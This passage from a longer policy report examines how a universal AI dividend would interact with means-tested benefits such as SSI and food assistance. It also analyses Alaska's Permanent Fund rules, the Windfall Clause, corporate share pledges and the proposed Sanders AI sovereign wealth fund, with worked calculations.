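The amounts are each person's net gain over a year under spring 2026 rules, ignoring tax. The mother does better with a yearly payment and the disabled woman with monthly payments, so no payment schedule can replace a disregard. If the dividend is taxable, as Alaska's is, the mother would also lose about $220 of her earned income credit unless the tax office disregarded the dividend too.

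The last column shows how a universal payment can give people a reason to keep their earnings low. The dividend has no income limit of its own, but it counts as income for food assistance, so the mother would have to earn less than about $33,600, instead of $34,650, to keep that benefit.

### When people save the money

The table assumes that people spend the dividend in the month it arrives. If the disabled woman already has $1,100 in the bank and saves the dividend, she has $2,145, which is $145 above the SSI asset limit. She then loses $994 every month until she spends the extra $145. If she keeps the money for two months, she loses more than the dividend was worth.

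The Social Security Administration's *Alaska Permanent Fund Dividends (AK PFD)* describes a man called James who received a $1,022 dividend in October 2017 and kept it in his account until March. He lost his Supplemental Security Income (SSI) for October because the dividend counted as income, and for the next five months because his savings exceeded $2,000. Alaska repaid the first four months for him, but he owed the agency for February and March. At the 2018 maximum of $750 a month, he could have owed $1,500, nearly $500 more than the dividend.

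A rule that ignores the dividend as income but still counts it as savings would protect only people who spend the money quickly. Roll and colleagues found that some recipients of public benefits were already keeping their savings low to stay eligible, and a yearly lump sum would give more people a reason to do so.

### Alaska's hold-harmless rules

Alaska has dealt with this problem for decades. Under state law, officials must ignore the dividend when they decide on public assistance, unless federal law requires them to count it (Justia, *2017 Alaska Statutes*, 2017). Federal law does require this for several programmes, so the state replaces the benefits people lose, under its hold-harmless provision.

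Someone who loses assistance solely because of the dividend can receive the same amount from the state for up to four months, according to Justia's *2024 Alaska Statutes* (2024). People who lose Medicaid for that reason get state-funded medical care, also for up to four months. According to a budget document from the Alaska Office of Management and Budget, the payments also replace SSI, food assistance, cash welfare and the state's own supplement for elderly and disabled people, but the document does not list housing aid.

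For SSI, the state and the Social Security Administration handle most of the process without involving the recipient. The dividend arrives in October, and early the next year the state sends the agency a list of SSI recipients who received it. The agency calculates how much SSI it overpaid each person and bills the state. People who apply for SSI around the time of the dividend have to ask the state for help instead.

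Protecting Alaskans from benefit cuts caused by the dividend is cheap. In 2001 it cost $27.34 per dividend recipient, about 1.5% of that year's payment of roughly $1,850, according to an Alaska Legislature document on a bill to cut back the protection. The money came out of the dividend fund, so Alaskans received slightly smaller dividends to make up for cuts in largely federal benefits.

Officials can also mishandle the dividend. In 2011 a disabled couple in Alaska applied for food assistance shortly before each of them received a $1,174 dividend. Food assistance subtracts 30% of a household's net income from the maximum benefit. With the dividends counted, that 30% came to $1,096.50 for October, more than the $438 maximum for two people, so the couple were due nothing that month. The state correctly gave them a $61 hold-harmless payment, but it also refused their application and told them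 to apply again. In January 2012 the Alaska Office of Hearings and Appeals found in its *Fair Hearing Decision* that officials should have approved the application and suspended the benefit for October.

In 2025 a mother of two teenagers appealed after Alaska refused her food assistance because of dividends she had saved for her sons. The state reversed the refusal because court orders prevented her from withdrawing the money. A parent who had saved without a court order would have had a weaker case.

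Alaska had to compensate people for lost benefits because a state can't change federal rules. With a national dividend, it would be simpler for Congress to change those rules so that benefits don't fall than to pay people back afterwards.

### Rules that Congress has already written

Under section 6409 of the US tax code, a tax refund or an advance payment of a refundable tax credit never counts as income when a programme decides who is eligible for benefits and how much they get. It also doesn't count as savings for 12 months after it arrives. The rule, reproduced in Tax Notes' *Refunds disregarded in the administration of Federal programs and federally assisted programs*, covers every federal programme and every state or local programme that receives federal money. It applied to the pandemic cheques because Congress paid them as advance tax credits.

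If Congress paid an AI dividend as a refundable tax credit, the same protection would apply automatically, including to monthly advance payments. The disabled woman and the mother would both keep the full $1,045. But the savings rule suits a one-off refund better than a payment for life. If the disabled woman saved every dividend, $2,090 of her savings would count after two years, and she would lose her SSI. A permanent dividend would need a permanent exemption for money saved from it, or a much higher asset limit.

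Congress has also protected some payments to Native Americans. Housing agencies must ignore the first $2,000 a year of certain income from land that the government holds in trust, and a similar exemption applies to cash payments from Alaska Native corporations. In an AHFC example, a man who receives $4,400 a year from such a corporation has $2,400 of it counted as income. Since July 2025, payments from Alaska Native settlement trusts to elderly and disabled people have not been counted either, but that exemption ends in July 2030.

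A dollar limit reduces the cost of a disregard. A $2,000 limit would cover all of a $1,045 dividend but only a sixth of a $12,000 one, and inflation would reduce its value each year unless the law raised it.

### Waivers for guaranteed income pilots

Organisers of American cash trials have had to negotiate exemptions one benefit programme at a time. The $1,000-a-month trial got fewer exemptions in Texas than in Illinois. The organisers of Baby's First Years worked with officials in each state to keep the payments from reducing mothers' benefits.

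Food assistance rules help explain why it is harder to keep government payments from counting as income than charity payments. A state may ignore a type of income for food assistance if it already ignores it for cash welfare or for some Medicaid decisions. But it may not ignore regular payments from a government source, even if the money passes through another organisation first. This restriction applies to a city that funds its own pilot, and would apply to any state that wanted to protect its residents' AI dividends.

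The $1,000-a-month trial left out households on disability benefits, so it doesn't show how a national dividend would affect people's work if it reduced their SSI.

### What the AI wealth fund bill leaves open

The *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, Senator Sanders's bill to give the public a stake in AI companies, contains no rule on how other programmes should treat its payments. It lists Alaska's recent dividends among its findings but does not copy the state's hold-harmless provision. The money could go to direct payments or to health care, education, housing and other needs, "in such manner as Congress may provide." The bill does not specify the size or timing of payments, or whether they would be tax credits.

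Section 6409 would probably not keep the dividend from counting as income for benefits. The bill would put the fund in the tax code, but a cheque from the fund is neither a tax refund nor an advance payment of a credit. If a later law sent people the money without exempting it, existing rules would count a regular payment as income for SSI and food assistance, and states could not exclude it from food assistance income on their own.

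This is easy to fix, because both programmes already exclude any income that another federal law requires them to exclude. One clause barring federally funded programmes from counting the payment as income or savings would be enough. An early bill lacks this clause, but its supporters have left nearly everything about the payment to later legislation, so the omission doesn't show that they want benefits to fall. The later legislation would need to include the clause before the first payment goes out.

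A disregard costs money, since the government would keep paying benefits that it could otherwise cut. It can also look unfair, because a woman who earns an extra $1,045 loses part of her food assistance, while her neighbour who receives the same amount as a dividend keeps all of hers. The best defence of a disregard is that a means test is supposed to identify people who have less than others, and a payment that everyone receives leaves those differences unchanged.

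### Replacing benefits with the dividend

Some supporters of basic income would instead use the dividend to replace existing benefits. That makes no sense for a dividend of $1,045, which is about one month of SSI. It is a serious option for $12,000, because replacing the benefits would remove their overlapping tapers. The table compares what four households receive now with what they would receive if a $12,000 dividend for each adult replaced SSI, food assistance and the two main tax credits for families. It assumes that Medicaid continues.

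| Household | Receives now | With the dividend instead | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disabled person living alone on SSI | $11,928 | $12,000 | +$72 |
| Couple, both on SSI | $17,892 | $24,000 | +$6,108 |
| Single mother of two earning $30,000 | $14,220 | $11,420 | −$2,800 |
| Single worker without children earning $40,000 | $0 | $12,000 | +$12,000 |

(The mother's amounts are after income tax, which her child tax credit now covers. The table leaves out whatever new tax pays for the dividend.)

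Work incentives would improve substantially. The mother would keep about 82 cents of each extra dollar she earned instead of 35. The disabled person could take a part-time job without losing half her pay to SSI reductions, and she could have more than $2,000 in savings. For someone who can work a little, the freedom to work and save may be worth more than the $72.

But the mother would be poorer unless she earned about $3,400 more, and people with higher needs would lose more. A disabled person who also receives food assistance could lose up to $298 a month of it, far more than the $72. If the dividend replaced childcare help too, Roll's St. Louis mother would lose nearly $15,000 of support in exchange for $12,000. If it replaced Medicaid, people with serious illnesses could face bills far larger than the dividend. An equal payment doesn't vary with rent, disability or childcare prices, which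 is why governments created separate programmes for them.

In its 2018 survey of the Finnish economy, the OECD simulated replacing many benefits for working-age people with an equal payment. Finland's poverty rate rose from 11.4% to 14.1% in the simulation because the money was spread over more people. When the OECD instead simulated merging the benefits under one taper, as Britain did with Universal Credit, the rate fell to 9.7%. Finland's benefits are more generous than America's, so these figures don't apply to the United States. But Hoynes and Rothstein's argument suggests that replacing benefits with an equal payment would raise poverty there too, unless the government added a lot of new money.

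AI rent could supply that money, and a larger dividend would leave fewer people worse off. At $12,000 for each adult and $6,000 for each child, the mother would receive $24,000 and be about $9,200 better off than now. A government could also let people choose between the dividend and their existing benefits. In his 2020 presidential campaign, Andrew Yang proposed $1,000 a month for every adult, which people could take in place of SSI, food assistance and cash welfare. At 2026 rates, a disabled person who gave up only SSI would gain $6 a month. Yang planned to fund the payment partly with a 10% consumption tax, so higher prices would probably leave that person worse off.

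A government could instead replace the benefits with the dividend and promise a top-up to anyone who would lose. The mother would then receive her dividend plus $2,800. But she would need less help as she earned more, so the top-up would have to shrink. That would bring back a taper for people whose needs are too high for the dividend to cover.

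## What would the Windfall Clause pay, and to whom?

Companies could also promise a windfall dividend by contract, without waiting for a government to tax them. In *The Windfall Clause*, O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues (2020) proposed that AI firms bind themselves to give away part of their profits if those profits ever became enormous. The firm would pay a separate organisation, called the distributor, which would use the money to benefit people everywhere. OpenAI helped fund the research, but no AI company has publicly signed such a clause.

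### The schedule

A firm's payment would depend on its yearly profit before tax as a share of gross world product (the value of everything the world produces in a year). O'Keefe and colleagues offered the rates below as an illustration. The dollar amounts assume world output of $120 trillion, roughly today's level.

| Profit as a share of world output | In dollars | Share of the profit in this bracket that the firm gives away |
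|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | Up to $120 billion | 0% |
| 0.1% to 1% | $120 billion to $1.2 trillion | 1% |
| 1% to 10% | $1.2 trillion to $12 trillion | 20% |
| Above 10% | Above $12 trillion | 50% |

Each rate applies only to the profit inside its bracket, as with income tax. For a firm that earns between 1% and 10% of world output, W, the sum is:

payment = 1% × (0.9% of W) + 20% × (profit − 1% of W)

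Suppose a firm earns $600 billion in one year and $6 trillion in a later year. The last column shows the firm's payment divided equally among the world's 8.3 billion people.

| Yearly profit | Payment | Payment as a share of profit | Per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| $600 billion | $4.8 billion | 0.8% | $0.58 |
| $6 trillion | $970.8 billion | 16.2% | $117 |

O'Keefe and colleagues considered a firm that earns $5 trillion in 2060 (in 2010 dollars), when they expected world output to be $268 trillion. The firm would owe $488 billion, or about $49 each for 10 billion people.

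Even the $117 dividend is only about an eighth of what Alaska paid each resident in 2025. One firm would have to earn about $24 trillion, a fifth of world output, to fund $1,000 for everyone in the world. O'Keefe and colleagues find it hard to imagine any firm earning more than a tenth of world output.

Korinek and Lockwood see the clause as a form of private insurance. It costs a firm little in most futures and pays out if a single company takes a large share of the world's income. But it insures only against that concentration. If ten firms each earned $600 billion, they would owe $48 billion in total, compared with the $971 billion that one firm would owe on the same $6 trillion. The $48 billion would provide a dividend of about $6 a person, though just as many people might have lost their jobs.

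### What the clause does to the firm's incentives

A firm can face a cliff just as a worker can. If it owed 20% of its whole profit once that profit passed 1% of world output, its bill at the $1.2 trillion line would jump from $10.8 billion to $240 billion. It would have to earn about $290 billion more to make up the loss, so it would have good reason to stay just below the line. Under the marginal schedule, the first dollar above the line adds only 20 cents to its bill. O'Keefe and colleagues made it a design requirement that a firm should always keep more when it earns more.

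The schedule still lowers the reward for further profit, and corporate tax lowers it more. US law lets a company deduct charitable gifts only up to 10% of its taxable income, and under these rates a firm's donations would exceed that limit once its profit reached about 2% of world output. Above that point, with a 21% federal tax, the firm would lose about 39 cents of each extra dollar of profit to the clause and the tax combined in the 20% bracket, and 69 cents in the 50% bracket.

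Because the rates apply to profit, they reduce the normal return as well as economic rent. The data centre in the earlier example earns $100 million a year, and its investors require $80 million. Ignoring tax, a firm in the 20% bracket would keep exactly $80 million, while a firm in the 50% bracket would keep $50 million and so would not build it.

O'Keefe and colleagues reply that such profits are so unlikely that the clause barely affects what firms do now. They add that a firm would always keep at least half of any extra profit, and that at that level of wealth, sharing the gains matters more than encouraging further innovation. The first argument is convincing for a firm far from the threshold, but it doesn't apply once a firm has crossed it. Letting firms keep half also does little to preserve their incentives, since many worthwhile projects would not go ahead under a 50% levy.

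Investors might also prefer a rival that had not signed. To address this, the researchers suggest paying the distributor in shares and giving new investors a class of shares with first claim on the profits. They concede that if the clause cannot avoid such bad incentives, it may not be worth pursuing. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) is more optimistic. In its mathematical model of firms competing to build powerful AI, joining benefits firms in many scenarios and they rarely want to withdraw. The model describes how rational firms would behave under its assumptions, but real firms have already had six years to sign.

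### Moving the profit out of reach

Profit is easy to manipulate. In *The Missing Institution*, Yelizarova argues that firms could shift, hide or reinvest it, and put off reaching a threshold indefinitely. She is a founding researcher of the Windfall Trust, which took up the idea of sharing AI wealth worldwide.

O'Keefe and colleagues addressed three ways a firm might try to avoid paying. If it booked its profits in a subsidiary, they would still count, because the clause would bind the parent company and cover the whole group's profits. If it tried to pay everything out to shareholders before settling its debt to the distributor, it would run into company law, which allows dividends only from what remains after liabilities. If it sold its AI to a company that had not signed the clause, the sale price would count as profit, and shareholders would lose by accepting less than the technology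 was worth to the firm.

Firms could still reduce what they owe. If the firm earning $6 trillion split into two independent companies earning $3 trillion each, together they would owe $742 billion, which is $229 billion less than the single firm would. To prevent this, the contract would have to bind every successor company. A firm could also spend heavily on research, which lowers this year's profit and raises the value of its shares. O'Keefe and colleagues considered using the firm's stock market value instead of its profit, since managers cannot push that down without angering shareholders. But a company with a high share price and no profit would then owe money it might not have.

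Yelizarova points out that much of the gain from AI could also go to chipmakers, cloud providers and companies that replace staff with AI. A clause signed only by AI laboratories would collect nothing from these companies.

### Would the promise hold?

American company directors must act in the interests of shareholders, so a shareholder might sue to stop a gift of $971 billion. O'Keefe and colleagues answer that a court should judge the clause by what it was expected to cost on the day the directors signed it. They assumed that a firm in 2019 had a 1% chance of owing $488 billion every year from 2060, and they discounted future payments by 10% a year:

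expected cost today = 1% × ($488 billion × 0.9⁴¹) / 0.1 ≈ $649 million

That is about 60% more than the largest corporate donor in the United States gave in 2015, so it is large but not absurd. The cost depends heavily on when payments start. If they started in 10 years instead of 41, the same 1% chance would cost about $17 billion today. The legal defence therefore weakens as a windfall comes closer. Firms also become less willing to sign, which is why O'Keefe and colleagues called the project time-sensitive.

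*The Windfall Clause* argues that Delaware courts, which handle many disputes involving large US companies, would probably enforce the contract once a firm has signed it. Shareholders would have three years from the signing to challenge it. Even if the firm received nothing in return for its promise, American courts often enforce a pledge to charity when others have relied on it.

Enforcement also needs someone willing to sue and a remedy that works. *The Windfall Clause has a remedies problem*, a legal analysis posted online, examines whether a court could award damages or order the firm to do what it promised. The distributor is the other party to the contract, and two parties can usually change a contract if both agree, so a distributor that the firm controlled could release it from its promise. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest giving an outside group the right to sue the distributor's managers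 if they misuse the money. That right could also cover managers who fail to collect it.

A firm that owed hundreds of billions would be one of the most powerful organisations in the world, able to outspend its opponents in court or pressure lawmakers. The researchers propose that the firm pay the distributor's legal fees and let the distributor use any AI that would give the firm an advantage in litigation. They admit that no contract can secure the rule of law by itself.

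The clause is a contract, so it cannot stop a government from taxing the same profits. O'Keefe and colleagues would let a fair and widely accepted global tax replace the clause, with an independent body judging whether a particular tax qualified. They prefer the clause to a national tax mainly because the firm's home country would keep most of the revenue from a national tax.

### Who would receive the money

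O'Keefe and colleagues explain how to collect the money in far more detail than how to distribute it. They leave open whether to give equal shares to every country, equal shares to every person, or more to poorer places. Their appendix sketches three distributors: a fund whose experts make grants to the most effective projects, a trust with every living person as an equal beneficiary, and a set of teams that apply AI to problems such as disease and poverty.

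The table shows what $971 billion could provide under different rules.

| Rule | People paid | Each gets | Effect on the reward for work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal cash worldwide | 8.3 billion | $117 | None |
| Poorest tenth of people, by income test | 830 million | $1,170 | Cliff at the income limit |
| Everyone in the poorest places, up to a tenth of the world | 830 million | $1,170 | None for an individual |
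| Grants for health and other services | Nobody in cash | $0 | None |

Equal cash payments would do little to discourage work. Even if a worker responded as strongly as American lottery winners did, she would cut her earnings by less than $60 a year. But someone on SSI who got the $117 once a year might keep only $80 of it, because SSI also counts private money as income. At the lower profit level, each person's dividend would be 58 cents, less than the cost of sending it. Until the sums grew, the distributor would do better to save the money or spend it on services.

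An individual income test would be hard to run where most people work informally and no tax office records their pay. It could also be harsh, since someone earning $1,000 a year, just under the limit, would lose $1,170 by earning slightly more. A taper would soften this but would still need income records.

Choosing places instead of people avoids both problems, and paying whole villages did not reduce work in the Kenyan trial. At that trial's rate of about $270 a year, $971 billion would cover 3.6 billion people. This rule would miss poor people in richer places, and it might encourage people to move to places that qualify. If payments ended once a village grew richer, the whole village would lose them at once, though one worker's extra earnings would have little effect on when that happened.

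Services avoid these problems. A family doesn't lose a mosquito net when it earns more, though it can't use the net to pay rent. Services may also do more good per dollar. O'Keefe and colleagues cite GiveWell, a charity evaluator, which found this for malaria prevention and treatment of intestinal worms when compared with cash. They therefore think cash should be at most part of the plan.

The distributor could also pay national governments, which already have ways of reaching their citizens. The effect on work would then depend on each government. One could pay an equal dividend, another could add a means-tested benefit with its own taper, and a third could cut wage taxes. Some officials would steal the money. For their grant-making fund, the researchers suggest limiting what a single country can receive and banning managers from approving grants that mainly benefit their own country. American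 states would also find it harder to disregard a government payment when calculating food assistance than a payment from a private trust.

A trust would give people the strongest claim, since beneficiaries can sue trustees who mismanage their money. It could also invest some of each payment, which would help because income from the clause would be erratic. If the firm's profit fell from $6 trillion to $2.4 trillion, an equal dividend would fall from $117 to $30.

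Yelizarova's global dividend would also give every person a lasting claim, but it would start as an income floor for the poorest communities and reach more people as the money grew. That order makes sense while the sums are small, and it fits the evidence from Kenya. She compares Alaska, where the state can cut the dividend, with the Eastern Band of Cherokee Indians, whose members have a right to theirs under tribal law. She also notes that many Russians sold their privatisation vouchers cheaply in the 1990s, which is a good reason to stop people selling their claims. Her essay gives no amounts, and she thinks the voluntary clause is too weak to pay for the dividend without other sources, such as taxes or shares in AI firms.

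### What companies have promised instead

AI companies commonly promise to benefit humanity. *Public Good or Private Gain?* (Lévesque, 2026) quotes one such promise each from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, and none of the three mentions a sum of money. OpenAI once had something closer to a clause, which limited its first investors to 100 times what they put in and gave the rest to its nonprofit parent. In October 2025, according to Fortune (2026), OpenAI became a public benefit corporation, which must weigh a social purpose alongside profit. The nonprofit kept control, but investors now hold ordinary shares without a cap. OpenAI changed its own limit before it ever applied, and an independent distributor is supposed to remove that risk.

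Anthropic committed 5% of its stock to a new fund and said it might make direct payments to "specific populations" (*Investing in the public benefit*, 2026). It has since transferred 846.8 million non-voting shares, according to a Japanese news report on its final prospectus (日本時事新聞, *米アンソロピック、株式5％を「公益基金」に拠出 株価が5割上がるごとに最大2％追加*, 2026). The stake was worth about $70 billion at the $83 a share that investors paid when the company went public in November (Anthropic, 2026).

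The stake can grow with the company, as payments under the clause would. Each time the share price rises by another 50% and stays there for several months, the board may add up to 2% of the company's shares. If the price rose tenfold and the board approved every addition, the fund would hold about 15%. Unlike a claim on profit, shares can also have value while a company is losing money. Anthropic lost $80.7 billion in the first half of 2026, so it would have owed nothing under the Windfall Clause.

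But the company is bound to very little beyond the first 5%. It owns the fund, and 日本時事新聞 reports that the board decides on payments until it approves separate rules for the fund. Four managers will then take over, three of them Anthropic founders or executives. The founders can withdraw their voluntary promises to give away 80% of their own shares. Ortutay (2026) reports in *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* that experts think the company has wide leeway to decide whether it is benefiting society. Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell's Tech Policy Institute, told her the real test would come when the public benefit became costly.

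The fund is a limited-liability company, so it can pay individuals in ways a charity cannot, but it has to disclose less. Pollard and Grantham-Philips (2026), in *Ahead of massive IPOs, AI companies are sketching plans*, found that AI companies had not decided who would choose the beneficiaries. They also describe a $1 billion grant commitment by OpenAI's nonprofit and Elon Musk's pledge to donate some of his SpaceX shares. None of these is a contract to share future profits.

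US law requires private foundations, but not Anthropic, to spend 5% of their value each year. If Anthropic's fund did the same, it would spend about $3.5 billion a year, enough to give 42 cents to each person in the world or $12,000 to about 290,000 people. Anthropic says the fund could, for example, help workers whose jobs AI disrupts. If it paid them only while they were out of work, someone who found a $30,000 job would lose the $12,000, which would add 40 percentage points to their participation tax rate. Paying each worker a fixed sum for a set period, whether or not they found a new job, would avoid this.

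## Could a public AI wealth fund pay a dividend without a trap?

A government could take shares in AI companies by law instead of waiting for the companies to promise them. A public wealth fund could then hold the shares and pay everyone an equal dividend, which would not shrink as people earned more. Senator Sanders's American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act, introduced on June 18, 2026, would create such a fund, but Congress had not passed it by early December. *16 Nobel laureates just warned AI could displace workers* (Schena, 2026) reports a June survey in which about seven in ten Americans said AI companies should have to transfer half their stock to a public fund.

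### Half of every large AI company

Under the U.S. Senate bill, AI companies would pay a tax in their own shares. A company with 100 million shares would issue another 100 million and give them to the Treasury, which would then own half the company. The company would receive no money for the new shares, so its total value would stay the same and the existing shareholders' stake would be worth half as much.

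The tax applies to companies that take in more than $200 million a year from AI data centres, AI chips, large AI models or advanced robotics. A company with other businesses would have to separate them from its AI business within 90 days. The public would own half of Amazon's AI data centres, for example, but none of its online shop.

Each year Congress could spend 5% of the fund's average market value, minus running costs, on direct payments or other public needs. But the bill only authorises this spending. Under American budget practice, Congress would still have to vote for the money each year, so it could set the dividend at zero without changing the law.

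An equal cash payment would leave the reward for an extra hour of work unchanged. If Congress instead spent the fund's money on childcare subsidies with an income limit, it would create a new benefit cliff.

### The sum behind $1,045

The Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, in *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, estimated that the fund could start by paying more than $1,000 a year to everyone in America. With about 335 million people, the sum is:

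payment = 5% × $7 trillion / 335 million ≈ $1,045

A single mother of two would receive $3,135, because children would get the dividend too. The lottery studies and cash trials suggest that an adult who received $1,045 a year would earn between $105 and $520 less. The damage could be greater if other benefit programmes counted the money as income, which the bill does not prevent.

The fund would be worth $7 trillion only if the companies were together worth $14 trillion. The estimate uses share prices from before any levy, and investors would probably pay less for shares in a company that the government half owned. If the companies lost a fifth of their value, the payment would be $836.

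### Where the cash would come from

The fund cannot make payouts that require it to sell shares, so its most obvious source of cash is the dividends that AI companies pay their shareholders. Large American companies pay out a little over 1% of their market value each year on average, and many technology companies pay less. Anthropic is losing money, so it has no profits to share.

| Company dividends, as a share of market value | Cash for the fund | Payment per person | Missing from the $350 billion |
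|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | $0 | $0 | $350 billion |
| 1% | $70 billion | $209 | $280 billion |
| 2% | $140 billion | $418 | $210 billion |
| 5% | $350 billion | $1,045 | $0 |

The commission that manages the fund could use its votes to demand higher dividends. But the companies would have to pay out $700 billion a year to give the fund $350 billion, because the other shareholders would receive as much as the public. The companies could not spend that money on research or new data centres.

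The fund could also choose to sell shares, since the bill only prevents payouts from forcing it to. If companies paid 1% dividends, the fund would need to sell about 4% of its holdings each year, or $280 billion at first. It would keep its value if share prices rose by slightly more than 4% a year, but after ten years the public would own about a third of each company instead of half.

Selling shares back to the companies would avoid this loss of ownership. Many American companies return cash to investors by buying back their own shares. If the fund owned half of a company and supplied half of the shares that the company bought back, it would still own half afterwards. This works only for companies with cash to spare, which rules out a laboratory that is losing money.

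Congress could also make up the difference from general revenue or borrowing, but part of the dividend might then come from a tax on wages.

A payment that started at $209 and grew with company dividends would be more realistic than one of $1,045 from the first year. The problem is worse if the fund holds shares in private companies, because the bill values them at the latest transaction price or an appraisal. A laboratory that investors value at $800 billion would add $20 billion a year to what Congress may spend, even if it had never paid a dividend.

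### When share prices fall

Sanders's office says that if AI companies lose value, the companies would bear the losses, not the federal government. The government would have paid nothing for the shares, so it could not lose money it had spent on them. But the fund would own half of each company, so it would bear half of any fall in value, and everyone's dividend would shrink.

AI-linked stocks lost more than $1 trillion in one week in 2026, according to Quartz. If a lasting $1 trillion loss fell entirely on companies in the fund, it would lower each person's dividend by about $75 a year.

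The bill bases each year's spending on the average of the fund's month-end values that year. If share prices halved at the start of a year and stayed there, the payment would fall at once from $1,045 to about $522. Alaska's oil fund adjusts more slowly, because a 2018 state law limits withdrawals to 5% of the fund's average value over the first five of the previous six years. Under Alaska's rule, the bill's payment would stay at $1,045 for two years and then fall by about $105 a year for five years.

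The slower rule gives families time to adjust, but in the first two years after the crash, the fund would be paying out 10% of what it was then worth. A fund that invests only in AI companies would need the slower rule more than Alaska's fund does, because Alaska's spreads its money over many kinds of investment. But it would also run a greater risk of paying out too much.

### What Alaska's legislature did with its dividend

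Budget decisions have hurt Alaska's dividend more than bad investments have. The state paid each resident $3,284 in 2022, $1,312 in 2023, $1,702 in 2024 and $1,000 in 2025, although the fund grew over those years. The legislature set the 2026 dividend in an ordinary bill, and nearly 600,000 people qualified for $1,000 plus $200 of energy relief, according to Newsroom America's *Alaska to Pay Nearly 600,000 Residents $1,000 PFD Plus $200 Energy Relief* (2026).

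Alaska law still contains a formula that would pay residents about half of the fund's average earnings, or more than $3,000 each in 2025. The state followed the formula until 2016, when Governor Bill Walker vetoed about half the money for that year's dividend after oil revenue collapsed. In 2017 the state's Supreme Court ruled that the dividend must compete for money in the yearly budget like any other spending.

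Alaska's Permanent Fund has since become the state's main source of income. It was worth $91.9 billion in its 2026 annual report and sent the state $3.8 billion, about two-thirds of the revenue legislators can spend freely (Alaska News, *Permanent Fund sends $3.8 billion to the state as it grows*, 2026). It supplied another $4.0 billion for the 2027 budget and dividend (Alaska News, *Alaska's Permanent Fund had a banner year*, 2026). The $1,000 dividends cost about $600 million, or 15% of that $4.0 billion.

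Alaska has no state income tax or sales tax, and it cuts the dividend instead of taxing its residents. The cuts don't reduce the reward for work, because everyone loses the same amount however much they earn. Keithley (2026) objects in *Why the Permanent Fund Dividend is an important part of Alaska’s response* that the cuts make it harder for middle- and lower-income families to pay their bills. A $1,000 cut per person costs a family of four 8% of an income of $50,000, but less than 2% of an income of $250,000. An income tax would take less from the poorer family but discourage extra work.

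Alaska also shows that a rich fund can run short of money it is allowed to spend. The state constitution protects the fund's original deposits, so legislators can spend only the earnings, which sit in a separate account. The fund's trustees have warned that this account could run out even while the fund as a whole is worth tens of billions of dollars. An AI fund that could not sell its shares would face a similar problem from the start.

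Congress could protect the dividend from yearly budget fights by making it an entitlement like Social Security, which pays out without a yearly vote. A later Congress could still reduce it, but only by changing the law.

### Norway's budget and Taiwan's one-off payment

Norway also has an oil fund but uses it to support the government's budget instead of paying dividends. The fund is worth roughly $2 trillion, according to the Hoover Institution, or more than $350,000 for each of Norway's 5.6 million people. Under a guideline in place since 2017, the government aims to spend about 3% of the fund's value a year, which is its expected return after inflation. That is more than $10,000 a person, and it pays for about a quarter of the budget.

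Norwegians benefit from their wealth fund through public services and lower taxes than those services would otherwise require. Like an equal dividend, free services for everyone have no taper, but help with rent is usually income-tested.

Norway's fund is also a very different shareholder from the fund in the Sanders bill. It invests only abroad, spreads its money over thousands of companies and may own no more than 10% of the voting shares in any of them. The Sanders fund would own half of each of a few companies in one industry, mostly in the United States. Norway's success is therefore good evidence that a democracy can save a windfall for decades, but weak evidence that it can run the companies that produce one.

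Taiwan shows that a government can pay an equal dividend without a fund. In late 2025 it gave each citizen NT$10,000 (about US$320), with no income test, after tax revenue came in well above the budget, partly because of the boom in chips and AI servers. The opposition parties, which controlled the legislature, pushed the payment through despite the cabinet's objections.

A single payment like this hardly affects work, because nobody can count on receiving it again. Taiwan made a similar payment of NT$6,000 in 2023. If such payments became regular, people would plan around them, and the government would need to fund them even in years without a surplus.

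### What others have proposed

In April 2026, OpenAI proposed a Public Wealth Fund that would give every citizen a stake in economic growth from AI. According to Gardels, in *OpenAI Proposes A ‘Social Contract’ For The Intelligence Age*, the fund could invest in AI companies and in other firms that use AI, and could pay its returns directly to citizens. Holding both would make the fund less vulnerable to a fall in AI share prices than the one in the Sanders bill, and it would gain if most of the profit from AI went to the companies that use it.

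In *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026), OpenAI describes its ideas as "early and exploratory" and leaves policymakers and AI companies to work out who would pay. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, has separately suggested that companies above a certain value hand over shares worth 2.5% of their market value every year.

At that rate, the public would own half of a company after about 28 years. A gradual levy is a smaller shock to existing owners than the Sanders bill, but it discourages investment more directly. Investors who require an 8% return would need the company to earn about 10.8% a year to make up for the levy, so the levy would fall on the normal return as well as on economic rent.

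The Trump administration has discussed taking smaller stakes. It has made 30 investment deals worth $27 billion since January 2025, including stakes in Intel and U.S. Steel. Vice President JD Vance indicated in June 2026 that the White House would support extending the approach to AI companies. Schena notes that the income from the existing stakes goes to the government with no specified use, so an AI stake on the same terms would pay no dividend to anyone. But the returns could also fund payments to households, according to *US government could take stakes in major AI companies* (Deutscher, 2026).

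In July, OpenAI was in early talks about giving the government 5% of the company, and it hoped other AI labs would do the same. The shares might go into Trump accounts, investment accounts for children that Congress created in 2025, according to Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* (2026). A deal would probably need an act of Congress, because the government's stake in Intel relied on a chip subsidy law. If every company covered by the Sanders bill gave 5% at the same valuations, a 5% yearly payout would be about $104 per American.

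Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposes a plan that depends on how much AI damages employment. If unemployment reached about 5%, the plan would open existing investment accounts to more people and let them hold shares in AI companies. It mentions a basic income and public wealth funds only for unprecedented unemployment. Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, would fund a basic income by taxing "relevant companies" or raising capital gains tax, according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic CEO Floats Tax on AI Firms to Fund Universal Income* (2026).

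The Sanders bill lists Anthropic among the companies that have proposed a wealth fund, which overstates Anthropic's support. The quoted words come from Anthropic's *Preparing for AI’s economic impact* (2025), a list of other people's ideas which includes a warning that these are not necessarily the company's positions.

In Britain, the Labour MP Liam Byrne wants a permanent fund that takes a share of the gains when public money, data or infrastructure help a private company make a profit. *A Piece of the Machine* (Byrne, 2026) calls it a National AI Dividend Fund. The government could, for example, offer faster grid connections in exchange for shares. Byrne says that Microsoft and other firms have received connection dates as late as 2033. If a faster connection is worth £100 million to a company, the government could ask for shares worth £60 million, and the company would still be £40 million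 better off.

Byrne's approach has the least risk of deterring investment, because a company that dislikes the terms can turn the offer down. For the same reason, it can raise only as much as public help is worth to companies, which is probably far less than half the companies' value.

| Proposal | Who pays | Who receives | Income test | Reward for extra work |
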